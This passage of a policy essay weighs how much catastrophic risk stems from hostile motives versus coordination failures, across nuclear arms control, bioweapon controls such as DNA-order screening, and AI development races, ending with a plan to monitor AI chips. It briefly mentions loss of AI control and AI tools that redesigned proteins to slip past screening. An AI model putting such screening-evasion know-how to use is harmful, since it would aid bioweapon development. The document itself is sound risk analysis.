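But leaders may still listen to the public. Smetana and colleagues asked British members of parliament, and British and American officials, to advise on a response to a hypothetical Iranian chemical attack that had killed thousands of their country's troops. Participants were more willing to recommend a nuclear strike if they had read that the public strongly supported one. When the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack, public opinion had a clear effect only on the British officials.

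The surveys are good evidence that the public has no absolute taboo, but much weaker evidence about why leaders have held back since 1945. If fear of setting a precedent is the main restraint, it could disappear once a government is convinced that nobody will copy it. But unlike a moral taboo, that fear can restrain people who feel no sympathy for the victims.

### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think humanity may need to change its motives more directly. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral feelings developed in small groups with simple tools, which is also the idea behind Wilson's phrase about paleolithic emotions. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause, and hardly responsible for harm they cause with millions of others.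 Their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

Persson and Savulescu add that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A driver could kill a dozen pedestrians on almost any day, but may never have a chance to save a dozen lives. Technology makes the harm larger, so that a small group with a pathogen might kill millions. In a 2008 paper, they warned that drugs or genetic changes that made people more intelligent could increase the danger, because more people could then make such weapons.

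In their view, democracy doesn't solve the problem, because politicians who ask voters to make sacrifices for distant strangers or future generations tend to lose elections. They conclude that people need more altruism and a stronger sense of justice. They support moral education but doubt it will be enough, so they also want research into moral enhancement, which would use drugs, genetic changes or other biological means to improve people's moral dispositions.

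No treatment exists that can change these motives. One candidate was oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found in 2005 that people who inhaled it trusted strangers with more money, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues failed to reproduce the overall effect in a larger study in 2020. In 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made people favour their own group.

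Favouring one's own group could make war more likely. In the Iran surveys, people who supported a nuclear strike did so mainly to protect American soldiers. A drug that strengthened ordinary compassion might also strengthen the wish to protect one's own soldiers, unless it extended people's concern to civilians on the other side.

A treatment that did work could be misused. Whoever controlled it would have to decide what counts as moral, and a dictator might choose obedience. Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, as education is, because those who most need it are the least likely to want it. Compulsion would make the danger of misuse worse. The philosopher John Harris objects that good behaviour has moral value only if people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone made kinder by a treatment would be no less free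 than someone born kind, which answers Harris better than it answers the worry about dictators.

The treatment would also have to reach almost everyone to prevent terrorism. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. A treatment that always worked and reached 99% of them would leave 80, and the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 55%. Reaching 99.9% would leave eight and reduce the chance to about 8%. People planning mass murder would probably be more likely than others to avoid treatment.

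With climate change, by contrast, moderate changes in many people's motives could help a great deal, because a majority of voters can pass a carbon tax even if the rest remain selfish. But children treated today would not be running governments for several decades, and adults with ordinary motives would have to agree to the programme and pay for it. A government that made its own citizens less willing to fight might also fear a rival that had not done the same.

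### Changing what people do with their motives

People often change their behaviour without becoming more altruistic. For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, partly because a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a good husband. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie describes how reformers formed associations around 1900 whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice largely died out within a generation. Parents still wanted good marriages for their children, but the pledges meant that a daughter with natural feet could now marry well.

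This was a coordination game, and the pledges changed what each family would gain by stopping, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did for governments. The warning about nuclear precedents changes a belief instead. Someone who cares only about American lives may oppose a strike once they expect it to lead to more American deaths later.

Shame can also change behaviour without changing people's desire for respect, but not reliably. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, naming and shaming led players to promise more without giving much more. The Chinese families had a stronger reason to keep their promises, because their neighbours could see whether they did and might refuse a marriage if they didn't.

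Such changes can happen much faster than basic human motives can change, and they don't require everyone to become kind. But they work only if people want something that others can offer or withhold. A government that wants trade and allies has a lot to lose by breaking a norm, whereas a terrorist who wants the admiration of a violent movement may gain respect by breaking it.

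## Can hostile intent be contained? Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

People who want to cause a catastrophe may be unable to, or may not dare to. How reliable these barriers are depends partly on how many people could do the harm. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and everyone knows which they are. By contrast, many thousands of people have some training in working with pathogens, and after an attack the police might never find out who was responsible.

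### The security dilemma

Two governments that only want to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one of them chases a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit himself. For a government, staying at its post means disarming, and the worst result is to be disarmed while its rivals are armed.

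This is a coordination game, so trust would solve it. But Jervis points out that trust is harder for governments than for hunters, because a friendly leader can't bind the next one. A householder can also put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, while many of the things a state does to protect itself threaten others. For example, a navy strong enough to protect a country's shipping can also cut off its neighbour's.

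Russell thought Germany built its navy because the Kaiser envied that of his grandmother, Queen Victoria. Jervis argues that Germany had a strategic reason, because the British navy could seize its trade and colonies in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended. Both envy and fear may have mattered, but a British promise to leave German shipping alone could have eased only the fear.

The worse it would be to hold back alone, the more confident a government must be that its rival will also hold back. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will too. But if holding back alone could mean destruction, and the government values that at −10, it should hold back only if it is more than 92% sure of its rival. If it is less sure than that, it will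 arm even though it still prefers mutual restraint.

Jervis therefore looks for ways to make being cheated less disastrous. A state that could survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. For example, a government with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real, because it knows the missiles will survive.

### Revenge and status

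The submarines deter an attack only if the attacker expects someone to give the order to fire. Yet once a country is in ruins, destroying the attacker's cities gains it nothing. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that the threat is believable because everyone knows how much people want revenge. They think this desire evolved because it discouraged attacks, and that it does so best when people want revenge for its own sake, without weighing the consequences. The desire for revenge would explain why a country stations a few soldiers with an ally they couldn't defend. If an invader killed them, people at home would be angry enough to fight.

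The argument relies mainly on evolutionary theory and on research into apes and ordinary people, rather than leaders in a crisis. Deterrence may also require less certainty of retaliation than the argument implies. If a government would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation, a 2% chance of retaliation means an average loss of 20, which should be enough to deter it. Still, if McDermott and colleagues are even partly right, one of the ugliest human motives is helping to prevent nuclear war. They add that leaders sometimes wrongly assume a rival is driven by hatred, and so may miss a chance to compromise.

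Fear and status together seem to be driving China's recent nuclear build-up. The usual explanation is that American missile defences and precise weapons threaten China's ability to retaliate. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that this is the main reason. China didn't greatly expand its arsenal when the United States announced a vast missile defence programme in 1983 or left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Large fields of missile silos are also a poor answer to missile defence, and many Chinese nuclear experts hadn't expected them. When foreign researchers discovered the silos, state media said they were windmills, although it would have been easy to blame the United States.

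Zhao thinks President Xi expected relations to get worse and believes a larger arsenal will make the United States accept China's political system and live with it peacefully. Status matters too. Mao complained in 1964 that the imperialist countries "look down upon us" because China had no atomic bomb, and Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not have counted as a major power without one. Explaining the motives of such a secretive government involves some guesswork, but if this account is right, a technical concession, such as a limit on missile defence, would not be enough to stop the build-up. Chinese officials have said that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they deal with nuclear weapons.

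### What arms control achieved

In 1985, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping prepare the way for two treaties. The first, in 1987, eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles, and the second, START I in 1991, required large cuts in long-range weapons.

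The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date.

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
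| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

It is less clear how much of the fall was due to treaties. Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit recent agreements, because most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. Some of the cuts were also made without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. The treaties let each side check on the other, but the largest cuts came when the two governments had stopped expecting to fight.

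The cuts also reduced the damage a war could do more clearly than they reduced the chance of one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

The decline in nuclear warheads may be nearly over. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, although part of that increase came from a new estimate of Russia's forces. China is adding warheads faster than any other country. Even if it has more than 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile will be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States' today.

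### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

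Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official who said that extending the treaty would have helped neither the United States nor the world, since it left out China, as well as Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider agreement should also cover Britain and France. Both demands were defensible, but every extra country makes agreement harder, and China has little reason to accept a limit while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

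Neither side rushed to build more weapons. Russia said it would observe the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. By late September, negotiations on a replacement still hadn't begun, and a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

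On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated the 1985 declaration. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limiting weapons. The five officially recognised nuclear powers had made the same declaration in January 2022, shortly before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so repeating it means little by itself. A more hopeful sign is that Xi didn't repeat China's usual condition that the US and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

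That morning, Trump had told an interviewer that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him to do. If he means it, he finds it hard to give up warheads even though he thinks the United States has hundreds of times as many as it needs, which fits the argument from motives fairly well.

### Measures that don't depend on trust

Governments can still make nuclear war less likely without trusting each other. It helps to sort the possible measures by what a state would lose if its rival did nothing in return.

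| Measure | What happens if the rival doesn't reciprocate |
|---|---|
| Locks and safety devices on weapons | The state still gains, because its own weapons are less likely to explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands |
| Forces that can survive an attack | The state still gains, because it doesn't have to fire on a warning that may be false |
| A hotline | It is useless if nobody answers, but it costs almost nothing |
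| Taking missiles off high alert | The state could lose the missiles in a surprise attack |
| Deep cuts in warheads | The state may end up weaker than its rival |

The case for the safety devices is very strong. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Better switches would have been worth having even without a Soviet threat, because they reduce the risk of an accidental explosion.

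Survivable nuclear forces make a government less likely to panic, but they can also worsen the security dilemma, because a rival can't easily tell whether new submarines are for retaliating or for striking first.

Despite their hostility, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. On the day New START expired, they agreed to restore high-level military contact, which they had suspended in 2021, even though they couldn't agree on how many nuclear weapons each could have.

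But governments sometimes give up even these measures to show displeasure. The United States broke off talks with Russia on nuclear stability after the invasion of Ukraine. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting on arms control, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Earlier that year, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Governments seem to regard talking as a favour to a rival, even when it would help both sides avoid an accidental war.

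### Why a small group can matter

Building a nuclear arsenal takes large factories, a great deal of money and usually a state. A pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, so the size of the attack doesn't limit the harm. This is why Bostrom writes so much about small groups in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

Deterrence does little against some of these groups, because the threat of revenge has no effect on someone who doesn't expect it or doesn't care about it. A government has cities and a future to lose, but members of a doomsday cult may expect or want to die, and a lone attacker may hope that nobody will trace the outbreak.

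Wanting to cause mass death isn't enough to achieve it, though. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader predicted the end of the world, had trained scientists and plenty of money. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but failed to kill anyone with them. It then turned to a chemical weapon and in 1995 killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory. In these two cases, which are a small sample, a skilled insider was more dangerous with biological weapons than a well-funded cult.

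The number of would-be attackers and the chance that each succeeds matter equally. In the earlier example of 8,000 people who would release a deadly pathogen if they could, changing the minds of 99.9% of them still left about an 8% chance of an attack. If controls on materials and knowledge instead cut each person's chance of succeeding from 1% to one in a million, the overall chance would fall to 0.8%, even if all 8,000 remained just as hostile. Controls also have the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to find the attackers or get their agreement.

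Lack of skill may become less of a barrier to making biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to some of their strongest AI models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make one.

### A treaty without inspections

Governments have tried to control their own biological weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Nearly every country has joined. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought the programme added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show other countries a cheaper way to kill millions.

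The Soviet Union, which helped lead the campaign to eradicate smallpox, joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. It hid much of this work behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

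Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he had long believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Inspections might have shown him he was wrong, though rivalry and ambition would probably have kept much of the Soviet programme going anyway. Without inspections, even a government that complies with the convention can't prove it, so the security dilemma remains.

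The convention still has no verification system. Negotiators spent more than six years on one, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It objected that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories while missing real cheats. The objection had some merit, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon and can look the same from a satellite either way, whereas a missile silo is much harder to disguise. But the difficulty of catching every cheat doesn't explain why the convention has only about four permanent staff, compared with roughly 500 at the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In September 2025, Trump told the United Nations that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system could compare trade records and scientific papers, but inspectors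 would still need to be allowed into laboratories.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies sell DNA made to order, which researchers use for medicines, crops and ordinary experiments. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 have promised to do both. The group says it represents about 80% of the market.

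Attackers can choose where to buy, so a promise to screen orders from companies with 80% of the market won't stop 80% of attackers. If 19 of 20 companies screen perfectly, someone who orders from one at random has a 5% chance of getting through, but someone who tries them all will succeed. Screening is therefore a weakest-link good, like disease eradication. Honest companies also have a reason to want screening made compulsory, because they pay for it and their careless competitors don't.

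Voluntary screening of DNA orders has been too weak. In an FBI-approved test, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy pieces of a dangerous virus's genetic code from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that screening software often missed. The software's makers then updated it to catch about 97% of the designs most likely to work. It will need more updates like this for as long as people look for ways around it.

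The rules are still patchy:

- **United States.** A framework published in 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use companies that screen.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published guidance on screening in October 2024, but companies don't have to follow it.
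- **European Union.** In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

The American framework used the government's purchasing power, a quick approach that doesn't cover private buyers. Machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA create another gap, unless their makers build in screening.

Closing these gaps requires cooperation from company managers and legislators, who don't want a pandemic, so it doesn't depend on changing terrorists' minds. The managers and legislators are reluctant because of the expense, delay and inconvenience, which are the kind of obstacle that Barrett's methods deal with best.

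### Mirror life

Scientists can also decide not to create a danger. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might spread with few natural enemies. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

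Some of those who signed had been working towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells.

Researchers have found it harder to agree on where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and might make long-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. But some of the tools for making them would also make a mirror cell easier to build. A ban on creating mirror cells would affect almost nobody today, while a ban on those tools would stop useful work already under way.

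This restraint came early and easily because very few laboratories could work on the problem, nobody was making money from it, and a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers as much as anyone else. It would be rash to expect similar restraint with a technology that armies or companies already wanted. The appeal could still protect people from terrorists, even those who never read it, because a small group might be able to copy a published method but could hardly do a decade of original research on its own.

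### Cleaner air and better masks

If an attacker gets past every control, the next defence is to stop the pathogen from spreading. A skilled attacker might design a pathogen to defeat vaccines and drugs, but would find it harder to defeat a filter, which catches particles whatever genes they carry.

Ultraviolet lamps can disinfect air, but how much they reduce infection in real buildings varies. William Wells, an American engineer, put lamps in schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of the susceptible pupils in rooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54% in rooms without. Later trials in other schools found much less benefit, probably because the children also infected one another on buses and at home.

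Newer lamps use a wavelength called far-UVC, which appears to be much safer for skin and eyes, so they can shine in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment, they removed about 98% of the live bacteria floating in a room-sized chamber. Their effect on infections is less certain. A trial of germicidal ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear drop in respiratory infections in its main comparison, though a secondary analysis suggested a reduction of about 12%. People catch diseases in many places, so lamps in a few rooms may make little difference.

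Masks also protect people less in ordinary life than in the laboratory. A well-fitted respirator filters out at least 95% of small particles, far more than a loose surgical mask. Yet in an American trial with 2,862 health workers, published in 2019, about 8% of those told to wear respirators caught flu in a season, compared with about 7% of those told to wear surgical masks. Both groups wore them only near patients, and many probably caught flu elsewhere. In Bangladesh, researchers gave out and promoted masks in hundreds of villages during the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of people wearing them properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%.

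These trials give little hope of stopping flu with masks, but they are weaker evidence about a pandemic that killed a large share of those it infected, because people would have much more reason to keep their masks on. Governments could prepare by stockpiling reusable respirators, which last for years, for the people who keep water, power and food supplies going. That would protect a country even if it never learned who had started the outbreak.

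### Who has to cooperate

Safety from nuclear weapons depends on the people who could use them. No defence can reliably stop a large missile attack, so nine governments have to keep deciding not to launch one, out of some mixture of fear, self-interest and moral restraint. They managed the danger better when Washington and Moscow were on good terms, and renewed rivalry has already undone some of that work. The argument from motives is strongest here, although weapon locks and hotlines help even between enemies.

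When the attackers are a small group, safety depends mainly on everyone else. DNA companies, laboratories, employers and health ministries could block most attacks without the attackers' consent, and hardly any of them would object to the result. The remaining obstacles are cost and free-riding, which are easier to overcome than hatred, though the state of the screening rules suggests they are still difficult.

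A government that wanted a biological weapon would be harder to stop, because it could make its own DNA, train its own scientists and keep inspectors out. Masks and clean air would still help protect people, but other countries would have to rely on deterrence to keep the government from using the weapon, as they do with nuclear weapons. To deter an attack, they would need to be able to trace an outbreak to its source.

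## How much of the risk from AI comes from rivalry and profit?

Some of the people who build the most powerful AI systems also warn that these systems could cause a catastrophe. Unlike terrorists or hostile governments, they don't want to hurt anyone. If they take that risk anyway, the reason may be competition, profit, or not knowing how to make the systems safe.

### A race between careful teams

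*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of rivalry, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

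In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1. Their abilities could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both choose a safety of 0.9, each has a 50% chance of winning. Now one team cuts its safety by 0.01:

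- Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.009 on average.
- If it wins, which happens about half the time, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. That costs it 0.005 on average.

The cut is worthwhile, and the rival reasons the same way, so both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from cutting equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

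With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, winning matters less, cutting corners never pays, and both teams choose complete safety. In general, when nobody knows anyone's ability, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the top of the range of ability. The chance is zero if μ is at least e × n. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.

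The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams give the other figures in this table.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of ability | Risk if nobody knows any abilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
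| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's abilities. Suppose both teams know that one has an ability of 0.8 and the other 0.7, and that their enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.1, because the rival would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up. A close race between teams that know each other's abilities is therefore about as dangerous as a race can be, with a 90% chance of disaster in this example.

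Enmity in this model can include a team's sincere belief that its rivals would use AI to oppress people, since that belief would affect the team's choices in the same way as spite.

We can't use the model to estimate how much of the real danger comes from rivalry, because it assumes that a team that takes every precaution is perfectly safe, so all the danger in it comes from competition. Suppose instead that even the most careful team would fail 15% of the time. That would reduce every team's chance of success by the same proportion, so the two teams would still cut their safety to 0.5. The total risk would be 57.5%, and ending the race would lower it to 15%. The model also assumes that every team must compete, although a real developer can decline to build the technology.

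### The money at stake

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest on record. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Several of these companies sell chips or cloud computing, so if Anthropic expands, they may profit from sales to it as well as from their shares.

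The people who would have to decide to slow down now own a great deal of stock. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites estimates that each of the seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and that around 2,800 employees could hold at least $1 million each. The founders would still be very rich if they lost most of their wealth, so their personal fortunes may matter less than what the company owes to others.

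Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion of that due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments would absorb all its revenue for 13 years. Revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times that of a year earlier, so the company has some reason to expect growth, but it can meet its commitments only if that growth continues, and a pause of several years might ruin it.

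*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. On the day Anthropic went public, he promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

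We can apply the earlier test by asking how people would feel if everyone could trust everyone else to stop. By his own account, Amodei would be relieved, so his problem is a coordination failure. An investor who had just paid $83 a share might be appalled, out of economic interest. Both motives are present in the same company, and economic interest grows as more people buy its shares.

Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that a company generally gains customers and a stronger position by moving fast, while the benefits of being ready for an accident go mostly to other people. He also notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without such safeguards. This is reasonable for a company that thinks its own restraint would then achieve nothing, but it is also how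 safety falls in the race model.

Developers also disagree about where the danger begins, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger threshold was. Mengesha suggests a public registry in which AI companies and governments would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. Companies might put up money they would lose if they didn't do what they had said. This could help a company that wants to be careful but fears others won't be. It would do less to restrain a company that simply preferred the profit, unless the penalty was large.

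Anthropic's lobbying is harder to interpret. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates had complained it was weaker than the main bill Congress was already considering. Anthropic's bill didn't require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic agreed to change that wording. A company might well want such a bill because it put profit first, or because it thought a stricter one had no chance of passing.

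### Rivalry between governments

Governments have their own reasons to race, and companies repeat them. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises an essay in which Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He supported controls on chip exports to China. In the race model, this position counts as high enmity, held for a respectable reason. It is hard to argue someone out of it because an AI-powered dictatorship would be terrible.

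Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without explaining what these would be. China said in its account that people should always keep control of AI. After a summit in September, the United States had already announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Like the nuclear hotline, such a channel costs little and doesn't depend on trust, but it doesn't stop either country from building anything.

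### The risk with and without a deal

If we knew how dangerous AI would be in a world that cooperated fully, we could compare that with the danger we face now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has given estimates of this kind. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's plan, published in July 2026, to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI laboratories more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries.

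In an 80,000 Hours interview that month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that if the present race continues, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. He thought there was roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China carried out the plan, called Plan A. He and his co-authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

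The risk from AI can't be divided into a share caused by a lack of political will and a share caused by technical difficulty, because the two act together. If a driver speeds on an icy road and crashes, driving slowly would have prevented the crash, but so would a dry road, so we can't say that the speed caused 60% of it and the ice 40%. In the same way, a race is dangerous largely because alignment is difficult, and an easy solution to alignment would make the race much safer. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore doesn't show that a lack of political will accounts for at least 35 percentage points of the risk. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since losing control of AI might not always be a total catastrophe.

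*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into those from people who misuse AI, those from systems with the wrong goals, and those from AI's gradual effects on society. It treats race dynamics and corporate indifference as amplifiers that make all of these risks more likely and more severe.

We also can't tell from Kokotajlo's estimates whether politics or technical research is the better use of effort. Suppose the risk is 50% in a race and 15% under a deal, and the chance of a deal is 10%. The overall risk is then 46.5%. If diplomats doubled the chance of a deal to 20%, the risk would fall to 43%. Researchers could achieve almost the same reduction by lowering the risk in a race from 50% to 46%. The better choice depends on which of these is more tractable, and the estimates don't cover that.

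A world with a deal would probably differ from ours in other ways too. Governments might agree only after a frightening accident, or because AI had advanced slowly enough to give them time. Some of the difference in risk would then come from the accident or the slow progress rather than the deal. These are also the judgements of one well-informed person.

The two figures clearly reflect a view about the technical problem. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment given enough time, but that a few months would be nowhere near enough. He doubts that human researchers could do it alone even in a decade, and hopes that large numbers of trustworthy AI systems working as researchers could do it in a few years. Political will matters most if alignment is hard but solvable. Someone who thought alignment was easy would expect a deal to make little difference, and so would someone who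 thought it was impossible, unless the deal lasted forever.

### Could rivals check on each other?

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the plan, describes it as an arms control deal under which neither country would have to worry about the other cutting corners. The plan therefore has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

The plan relies on the fact that training the most powerful AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would take joint control of the supply, find existing chips, and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of these chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

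The monitoring would be cheap by the industry's standards. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

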